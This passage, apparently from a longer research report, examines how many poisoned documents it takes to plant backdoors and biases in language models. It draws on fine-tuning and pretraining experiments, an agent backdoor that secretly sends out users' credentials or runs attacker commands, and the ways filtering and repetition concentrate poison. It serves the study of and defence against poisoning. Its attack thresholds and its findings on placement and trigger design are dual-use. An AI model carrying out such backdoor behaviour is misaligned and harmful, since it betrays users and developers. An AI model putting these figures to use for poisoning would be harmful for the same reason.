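When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoning, the attack success rate gradually fell. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule. With one mixture, the backdoor weakened faster at first than with another, but it was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, text that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon became rare.

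Training against the behaviour itself worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

### The same test in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

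This test is slightly weaker than it appears. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one in which the model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions, so the larger datasets had more of those but no more refusals, which are the clean examples most closely related to the backdoor.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

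A program that searches for simple formulas fitted these results with

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large needs only about a sixth more poison to reach 80%. The rounded constants give totals that are too low (32 and 37), but the ratio between them doesn't depend on the 0.9. The researchers warn that slightly different data or search settings could have produced another formula. Their fit for Pythia doesn't include the size of the dataset at all.

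In fine-tuning, the order of the examples mattered more than the size of the dataset. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. The attack was most effective in these tests when the poisoned examples were placed at random, as poisoned web pages would be.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

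One proposed explanation for the constant number of poisoned documents is that two effects cancel out. Larger models train on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but they may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed, *N*, depends on the training tokens *D* and the model's parameters *M* like this, where *k* is a constant:

*N* = *k* × *D*ᵃ / *M*ᵇ

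The exponent *a* measures dilution and *b* measures sample efficiency. If developers always use 20 tokens per parameter, *D* is proportional to *M*, and *N* is proportional to *M*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. A constant *N* then shows only that *a* and *b* are about equal, and they could both be zero or both be large.

The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects, because the data varies fourfold while the model stays the same size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whatever the amount of data. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it took 100 to 200. If *a* were 0.5, four times the data would have doubled the number needed, and the increase would probably be visible in Anthropic's charts. If *a* were 0.1, the number would have risen by only 15%, which would be easy to miss. The Pythia and fine-tuning results also suggest that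 *a* is small.

The size of *a* matters because developers now train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900, about 94 times the ratio in the main experiment. If *a* is zero, 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model like that. If it is 0.1, the attacker would need about 390, and if it is 0.5, about 2,400. Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40 tokens per parameter, so their pretraining runs can't determine which value is right.

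Most of the evidence on sample efficiency comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of which were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that put security flaws into code. Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, possibly because the smallest was unusually easy to poison.

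Bowen and colleagues suggest sample efficiency as one reason for the trend. They also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. That can't explain the gibberish results, since the models in those experiments had never had safety training.

Other studies disagree about the effect of model size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model made the attacker's chosen mistake more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models needed more poison. On the same dataset, 3% was enough for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA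 model, while the 13-billion and 30-billion versions needed 5% and 10%.

Larger models probably learn many kinds of poison somewhat faster, but the effect is too inconsistent to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays so steady. In the 250-document runs, the 2-billion-parameter model began to learn the backdoor before either of the larger ones. If clean data barely dilutes the poison, there is also little dilution for larger models' sample efficiency to offset.

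A simpler explanation is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text, so clean text contains almost no examples that contradict the poison. Extra clean text can still weaken the backdoor by changing the model in other ways, as it did in the Pythia runs.

### When the share matters

This explanation doesn't apply to general degradation, where bad text competes with good text on the same subjects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models similar to Olmo on data with different shares of corrupted tokens. They compared each one's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without corruption. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

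Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

Here *ε* is the poison share, and *C* and *a* are constants that changed with model size and training length. (This *a* is unrelated to the one for dilution.) Under such a law, a fixed amount of corrupted text does less damage as the corpus grows. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything would have to increase the amount of corrupted text in proportion to the web data that developers use.

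A planted false belief may fall somewhere in between. The web usually has pages that give the right answer, so poisoned pages compete with other pages on the subject, but not with the rest of the web. What matters might then be the poisoned share of pages about, say, the two rivers being compared. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested beliefs only with poison at 0.1% of a fixed dataset, so their results can't show whether this is right.

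### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data sometimes makes poison work better. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the chosen name.

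Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. The ordinary lists show that the task doesn't. The researchers describe the effect with a simplified formula:

strength = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*h* + *q* × *m*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of exactly the same kind. For illustration, the researchers set the constants *c* and *h* to 1,500 and 50. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unlimited clean data would raise it only to 0.77, because the number of poisoned examples limits the strength.

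The number still mattered in the experiment. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The same share could produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one. But when batches contained less than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the effect. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so it isn't clear whether ordinary web text could strengthen poison in this way.

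### What "near-constant" doesn't mean

The figure of 250 documents is not a universal threshold. The number needed stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean data, but it changed a great deal when they changed the learning rate, which controls how far a model's parameters move at each adjustment. With the smallest GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset, raising the service's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Changing the dataset's size a hundredfold had a smaller effect.

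The result also depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples decided whether a backdoor took hold, but its hidden tool calls needed 750 to 1,000 of them. But Hu and colleagues planted a complex agent backdoor that almost vanished at low poison rates. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or for models larger than 13 billion parameters. The main experiment also stopped at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the gibberish backdoor would survive a company's post-training.

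Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post thousands of comments to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, bypassing any crawler or filter. A real curation recipe might well have removed their documents, since each ended in a long run of random tokens, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues note that perplexity filters may catch this kind of poison.

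Anthropic argues that knowing the exact number helps attackers less than it might seem, because they were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

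## Does the fixed-number result hold for other behaviours and after further training?

The fixed-number result holds only partly. In fine-tuning, other attacks also seem to depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed ranges from about 20 to more than 1,000. In pretraining, every attempt to plant a more complicated backdoor in an agent with 250 documents failed. When researchers used far more poisoned data, that backdoor still worked after clean post-training. Clean post-training did, however, remove most of a planted preference for one brand over another.

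Only experiments that change the amount of clean data can separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

### A hidden tool call in 161 fine-tuning runs

*SilentCall* varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, as a software agent that secretly sends away the user's credentials when a chosen condition appears in its context. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent made the hidden call in at least 90% of triggered tests, and repeated the combinations near the threshold for installation with four random seeds.

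No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up as much as 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Grouping the same runs by share gives a less regular pattern:

| Poison share of examples | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
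| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Success clearly becomes more common as the share rises, but probably much of this is because runs with a high share also tended to have more poisoned examples. The researchers cite the dip at 35–45% as evidence that the share doesn't decide the outcome, but that group has only 17 runs, so the dip could easily be chance. The failure of every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples is stronger evidence.

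The experiment shows that a high share of poisoned examples can't make up for having too few, but not that 1,000 would still work at a very low share. The largest clean set had 3,181 examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the data. Every run also went through its data twice, so runs with more clean data trained for longer, which could have hidden some of the effect of dilution.

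The threshold isn't sharp either. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The four models fitted their training data almost equally well, so a developer watching the training could not have told which ones had learned the backdoor.

The agent also learned from the clean examples when not to make the hidden call. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful models made the call in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did. With just 795 clean examples, the typical successful model made the call in 94% of untriggered tests, which would soon expose the attack. Someone poisoning a web crawl doesn't have this problem, because clean text always far outnumbers the poison.

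### Other fine-tuning attacks

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal the data it was fine-tuned on. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 while increasing the dataset from 2,500 examples to 10,000, so the poisoned share fell from about 4% to 1%. The attack extracted data about equally well throughout.

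This replicates the fixed-number result for a quite different goal, but over only a fourfold range. In a separate test, 50 poisoned examples often worked about as well as 200, so 100 may have been well above what the attack needed. If so, dilution would be harder to detect, as it was in Carlini and Terzis's image experiments.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* changed the number and share of poisoned examples together, so its results don't show which matters. The behaviour can appear abruptly, though. In the smaller of the paper's two models, 15 poisoned examples (2.7% of the data) had a barely detectable effect, 19 produced the behaviour about half the time, and 23 (4.2%) produced it more than 90% of the time.

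*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) says that earlier attacks of this kind typically used tens of poisoned examples. The agent in SilentCall needed far more, perhaps because it had more to learn. It had to carry on with the user's task, add one exact command, and leave that command out of its reply. But the studies also used different models and training settings, which can change the number needed severalfold.

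Poisoning a larger share of the data doesn't always strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues, who used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German, also varied the share of poisoned examples in a dataset of 30,000. The model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but never when none or all of them were. Too little clean data therefore made this backdoor disappear, whereas in SilentCall it made the behaviour appear everywhere.

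The difference probably comes from what the poisoned examples contain. SilentCall's examples include the hidden call, so the model learns to make it even with too few clean examples to teach it when not to. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists contain no German, and they say the model needs clean lists for contrast before it connects German with the trigger.

The researchers found the same effect with a behaviour that the poison partly displays. They fine-tuned models to call birds by outdated names, which can lead a model to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to prompts containing the trigger read this way. After the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. When they gave Gemma only 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total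 size, the figure fell to 7.7%. That comparison changes both the number and the share of poisoned examples, but it shows that clean data can't replace a minimum amount of poison.

### An agent backdoor planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned documents, or roughly 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. The planted behaviour was for an agent to run an attacker's command on the user's machine when a trigger appeared.

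The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. They started with examples of instructions and tool use, then used pairs of better and worse answers to teach safe behaviour, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The rare string was much harder to make work. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three seeds. "Best of 32" counts a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

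| Model | Ordinary trigger, best of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, best of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

All three models were trained on the same poison and clean data, so neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data can explain why success rose with model size. Results also differed widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the best-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

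Best of 32 is a reasonable measure of risk if many users encounter the trigger, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. In one run of the largest model, the rare trigger worked in about 4% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to work on every prompt, about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.96³²) would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 20% did, so the trigger worked repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

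The form of the poison also made a large difference. The results above come from documents that state, in ordinary prose, what the agent should do when it sees the trigger. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation transcripts of an agent behaving that way. With the same 0.1% share and the ordinary trigger, the transcripts gave the largest model a best-of-32 rate of only 3.2%. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore depend heavily on how they are written.

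### Lower doses of the same poison

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison. These are single runs with the rare trigger, again after all the post-training:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share of tokens | Success, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
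| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The first three rows use the same corpus, so the number and the share both fall 200-fold. Success also drops, as it should if either one matters. The small rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, as the researchers say. But the agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived.

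The other rows vary both the size of the corpus and the model. Three of the runs had the same number of poisoned documents, 50,000, but their success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Success didn't follow the poisoned share of the corpus or the size of the model either.

Chance may explain much of this. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, a model of the same size saw about ten times as many poisoned documents, which made up four times the share of its training data, but its best seed scored only 9.4%. That model had also trained on more clean text, which may have weakened the backdoor, but single runs aren't enough to tell.

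All five runs with 250 documents scored 0.0%, including one with the ordinary trigger at each model size. This shows that 250 documents aren't enough for this attack, but the number needed could be much higher and still not grow with the corpus.

Comparing the number of documents is also slightly misleading, because Souly and colleagues' documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, while 250 of Hu and colleagues' contained about 50,000. But length doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents had about half a million poisoned tokens and the agent still hardly ever ran the command.

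### Brand preferences after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues tested a planted preference instead of a backdoor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages favouring one of two rival companies, then checked which company each model favoured in passages it hadn't seen. Next, they used clean examples of chat and safe behaviour to teach the models to follow instructions. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model favoured the attacker's chosen company than a clean model of the same size did, averaged over three pairs of companies.

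| Model | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

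Each column keeps the share of poisoned data fixed. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones also trained on more poisoned text. This may be why 0.001% poison has a greater effect on larger base models.

Comparing models of different sizes that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens gives a rough test of the fixed-number result. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poisoned data and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model's poisoned share was a tenth of the smaller one's. The shifts were also close when the smaller model trained at 0.1% (18.6 points) and the larger at 0.01% (17.6 points).

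These pairs fit the fixed-number result. They are also some evidence against the idea that a planted belief depends on its share of the pages about a subject, because a larger sample of the web should contain more clean pages about both companies. In another pair, which fits less well, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the largest model by 11.2, with roughly 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens each. Model size also differs within every pair, so larger models could be learning more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

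Although the percentages are small, 260,000 tokens is more than 5,000 passages at about 50 tokens each, or about 20 times the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack. Someone using comments would have to get that many comments into the corpus to shift a base model by about ten points.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference after tuning. The test used 20 unseen passages for each pair of companies, so the remaining shifts of two or three points could be due to chance.

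The passages in this table imitate a conversation between a user and an assistant, so a developer could easily filter them out. Graf and colleagues also tried passages without speaker labels, which look more like real comments. These worked almost as well in the base models but had no effect in the largest model after tuning.

### Why did one survive and not the other?

The agent backdoor became more effective during post-training. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's best-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, and the later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean training taught it that format, which enabled it to carry out the planted instruction.

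Their explanation also suggests why a brand preference might fade. Clean training taught the agent how to use its tools without contradicting what it had learned about the trigger. A brand preference has no trigger and can affect the answer to any relevant question, so examples of balanced answers could weaken it even if none of them mentions the company. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' test, in which training against the planted behaviour nearly removed it.

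Another possible reason is that Hu and colleagues wrote their poison on thousands of topics in many styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 passages for each pair of companies. Varied documents may teach an association that holds up better in new settings. The two studies also used different post-training data and measured different things, and neither group tested the other's poison in its own pipeline.

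Larger models kept more of the agent backdoor but less of the brand preference, so neither trend can safely be extended to a company's largest models. Planted preferences don't always fade. Zhang, Rando and colleagues still detected planted beliefs after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

SilentCall doesn't show whether a developer's clean training would have removed the backdoor, because its second stage of training came from the attacker and rewarded the backdoor.

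### When the number has to grow with the data

Halder and colleagues also offer a theory of the power law they found for general degradation. The exponent usually isn't a whole number, which is surprising because a simple argument predicts 2. When a model is at its best settings, very small changes to them in any direction barely affect its error. If a share *ε* of poison moves the settings by an amount proportional to *ε*, the extra error should be proportional to *ε*².

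Their explanation depends on rare but informative examples. In their simplified model, the learner has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about one of them. A few clean examples carry far more information than the rest, and the lower the parameter *q*, the more common these are.

The learner limits how strongly any one example can affect it. A tight limit throws away information from the best clean examples, while a loose one gives poison more influence. Halder and colleagues calculate the damage at the best compromise, and the answer depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity:

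- If each quantity has only a few clean examples, damage is proportional to *ε* raised to the power *q*/(*q* + 2). One poisoned example can badly distort the quantity it concerns, and *ε* determines how many quantities this happens to.
- If each has plenty of clean examples, damage is proportional to *ε* raised to the power 2 − 2/*q*. Poison reaches every quantity, but clean examples dilute it.

For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset becomes 100 times as large, *ε* falls 100-fold. Damage then falls tenfold when clean examples are scarce and 100-fold when they are plentiful. Either way, the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the dataset to do the same damage.

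That conclusion assumes that the other constants stay the same as the data grows, but they changed in the researchers' own language models. The researchers also have not yet established the assumptions that link the simplified model to language models.

A rare trigger resembles an extreme version of the first case, a quantity with no clean examples, which may be why backdoors behave differently. This explanation extends the reasoning of Halder and colleagues, who did not measure backdoors.

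In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study backdoors directly, using a very small model that sorts points into two classes. An attacker moves some training points a distance *α* in a chosen direction, which serves as the trigger, and gives them the wrong label. They ask how large *α* must be for the attack to work when the poison share is *π*.

If the model can only reweight features it already has, the attack depends on *πα*², where *π* is the poisoned share and *α* is the trigger strength, so the *α* needed is proportional to 1/√*π*. If the model can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the attack depends on *πα*⁴, and the *α* needed is proportional to 1/*π*^(1/4). Cutting the share 10,000-fold then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, compared with 100 times in the first case. In experiments with small image datasets, networks that learned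 features needed a weaker trigger than those that didn't, at every share tested.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. It explains why a very low share of poisoned examples can work, but it doesn't predict a constant number. Their calculation assumes unlimited data, so it uses only the share. For a trigger of fixed strength, the attack needs a fixed share, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the dataset.

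In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models. By the second formula, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times as strong in the largest model, but the attack worked at least as well there without a stronger trigger. The formula could still be consistent with this result if a rare phrase is already much stronger than the attack needs. Nobody has measured the strength of a text trigger in a way that would test this.

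## What does heavy filtering do to the poison that survives?

Heavy filtering leaves fewer poisoned documents, but it raises their share of the corpus if they survive more often than clean text does. For a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the higher share matters only when the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens instead of the whole corpus. In the measurements so far, the poison's share has risen mostly because it is in English and much of the web is not.

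### How filtering changes the poison share

Suppose a crawl has *N* documents, and a fraction *ε* of them contain poison. If poisoned documents survive filtering at rate *p* and clean ones at rate *c*, the corpus ends up with *εpN* poisoned documents and (1 − *ε*)*cN* clean ones. The new poison share is

*ε*′ = *εp* / (*εp* + (1 − *ε*)*c*)

When *ε* is tiny, clean documents account for nearly all of the denominator, and the formula simplifies to

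*ε*′ ≈ *ε* × *p*/*c*

The last factor, *p*/*c*, is the enrichment ratio. If 30% of the poison survives but only 10% of the clean text does, filtering triples the poison share, even though it removes 70% of the poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents can't rise, because *p* can't be more than 1.

For the same reason, the enrichment ratio can't be more than 1/*c*. A filter that keeps half of the clean text can at most double the poison share, while one that keeps 2% can multiply it by up to 50. A heavier filter therefore raises the poison share more if the attacker's text always passes, though it also makes passing harder.

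### One full pass or a fixed budget

How often a model encounters the poison also depends on how much of the corpus the developer uses. If the raw pool contains *K* poisoned documents, the filtered corpus has *S* tokens and the developer trains on *T* tokens drawn at random from it, the expected number is

encounters = *K* × *p* × *T*/*S*

*T*/*S* is the average number of times the model trains on each document in the corpus.

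If the developer trains on the whole corpus once, *T* equals *S*, and the number of encounters is the number of surviving poisoned documents. Removing clean text then does not increase the risk from a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. It could still worsen general degradation, which depends on the poison's share of the corpus.

With a fixed budget, *T* stays the same while filtering makes *S* smaller. If the raw pool has *P* tokens, *S* is about *cP*, and the formula becomes

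encounters ≈ *K* × *T*/*P* × *p*/*c*

Without filtering, the model would have had *K* × *T*/*P* encounters, so filtering multiplies the number of encounters by the enrichment ratio. Many projects are closer to this situation, because computing costs limit how many tokens they can train on. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues selected 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from a filtered pool of 8.14 trillion.

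The table illustrates the difference with calculated figures, not experimental results. DCLM's raw pool has 240 trillion tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran DCLM's filters on a random sample of the pool and kept 2.1% of the tokens. Filtering the whole pool at that rate would leave about 5 trillion. Suppose an attacker has planted 10,000 documents of average length in the raw pool, and the developer trains on 260 billion tokens, as Souly and colleagues did for their largest model.

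| Filtering | Poisoned documents left | Encounters in 260 billion tokens | Encounters in one full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 11 | 10,000 |
| DCLM, all poison survives | 10,000 | 516 | 10,000 |
| DCLM, poison survives like clean text | 210 | 11 | 210 |
| DCLM, 0.1% of poison survives | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

In the second row, 260 billion tokens are about 5.2% of the filtered corpus, so the model trains on about 5.2% of the 10,000 documents. In the last row, the average is 0.5, so the model would most likely never train on the poison.

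Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed no more than 250 documents. With the fixed budget, this attacker would reach 250 encounters only if at least 48% of the poison survived. An attacker would need about 231,000 documents in the raw pool without filtering, but only about 4,800 if the developer filtered heavily and every poisoned document passed. If the poison survived at the same rate as clean text, filtering wouldn't change the number needed.

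These results depend on the token budget. With a budget of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, a model trained on the unfiltered pool would have about 625 encounters with the 10,000 poisoned documents, so the attacker wouldn't need filtering to reach 250. A model trained on the filtered corpus with the same budget would go through it three times and have nearly 30,000 encounters if all the poison survived. Souly and colleagues didn't test budgets that large, so 250 may not be the right target there.

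The 2.1% is also slightly high. DCLM's released corpus is about 1.6% of the pool, which would raise the 516 encounters to 684. The difference between the percentages probably comes from deduplication, since a small random sample contains fewer copies of the same page than the whole crawl does.

Concentration helps an attacker only by producing more encounters. In *SilentCall*, a high share didn't make up for too few poisoned examples.

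### Recipes that repeat good pages

When the training budget is larger than the corpus, the model has to train on some documents more than once. Developers also deliberately repeat text they think is especially good. In either case, the model can train on a single poisoned page several times.

Olmo 3's recipe removes duplicate text before adding repetition in a later step. It first deletes duplicate pages, then deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each. An attacker who pasted the same long passage under thousands of articles would probably lose most of the copies at this step. Comments like those that Graf and colleagues tested are usually shorter than the 500-byte minimum, so this step doesn't remove them.

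Ettinger and colleagues then repeat pages according to their quality scores, up to a maximum of seven copies, a limit they chose by experiment. In their example, the recipe drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times, though the actual amounts differ between topics. They also avoid repeating any whole source or topic more than about four to seven times.

Some of Olmo 3's smaller sources needed a lot of repetition:

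| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

A poisoned code file in this pool would therefore appear in training about three times on average, and a poisoned web page less than once. Getting into the code pool may be harder, however, because its makers selected files for educational value as well as format.

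An ordinary web page can get more weight than average if it scores well. A page that the recipe uses seven times has about 13 times the weight of the average page in the web pool, and 36 such pages would appear 252 times in training. For this kind of recipe, the enrichment ratio has to compare how many times poisoned and clean pages appear in training, because survival rates alone don't account for repetition.

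Smaller languages may be more exposed for a similar reason. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily reach a high share of the text in a language with few web pages. Developers who need more training text in that language than the web supplies will also have to repeat the text they have.

### Are seven copies as good as seven pages?

Nobody appears to have tested whether repeating one poisoned document works as well as using many different ones. Most experiments have used different documents. Souly and colleagues built each document from its own random excerpt and random tokens. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison on many topics and in many styles, and trained on their corpus only once. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which plants backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences, used a data loader designed to prevent any poisoned sequence from appearing twice.

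Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 poison passages. Even at the lowest poison share, their 709-million-parameter model must have trained on each one about 140 times. The model's preference also shifted on passages it had never seen, so it had learned more than the exact wording. But they didn't train a comparison model on thousands of different poison passages, so we don't know how much the repetition weakened the poison.

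Clarke and colleagues came closest to directly comparing repeated poisoned examples with a larger number of different ones, in the experiment that used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for about 21 times as many steps, it still never answered in German. When they used 100,000 different poisoned lists instead, it did so at most 4% of the time. These results hardly distinguish the two approaches, because the backdoor needed clean lists for contrast and neither run had any. Google's Gemma 3 4B did learn the backdoor from 100,000 different lists without clean data, giving 74% of its answers in German in one run, but the researchers don't report a matching test with repeated lists.

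Repeating a poisoned page may be less effective than using different pages because a model that sees one document many times can memorise the whole passage, whereas a trigger that appears in many different documents stands out as the thing they have in common. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of repeating clean text began to diminish after about four passes. If poison behaves similarly, a page used seven times would be somewhat less effective than seven different pages, but much more effective than one used once.

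The timing of the repeats may matter too. After the main pretraining, many developers add a shorter phase, called midtraining, that uses more high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how well poison persists through such a phase. Olmo 3's midtraining drew 22.4 billion tokens from a pool of 1.32 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. Each page in that pool had less than a 2% chance of selection, so this phase would add few encounters with web poison. But those encounters would come late, when less clean pretraining is left to weaken a backdoor.

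### How much do real recipes enrich poison?

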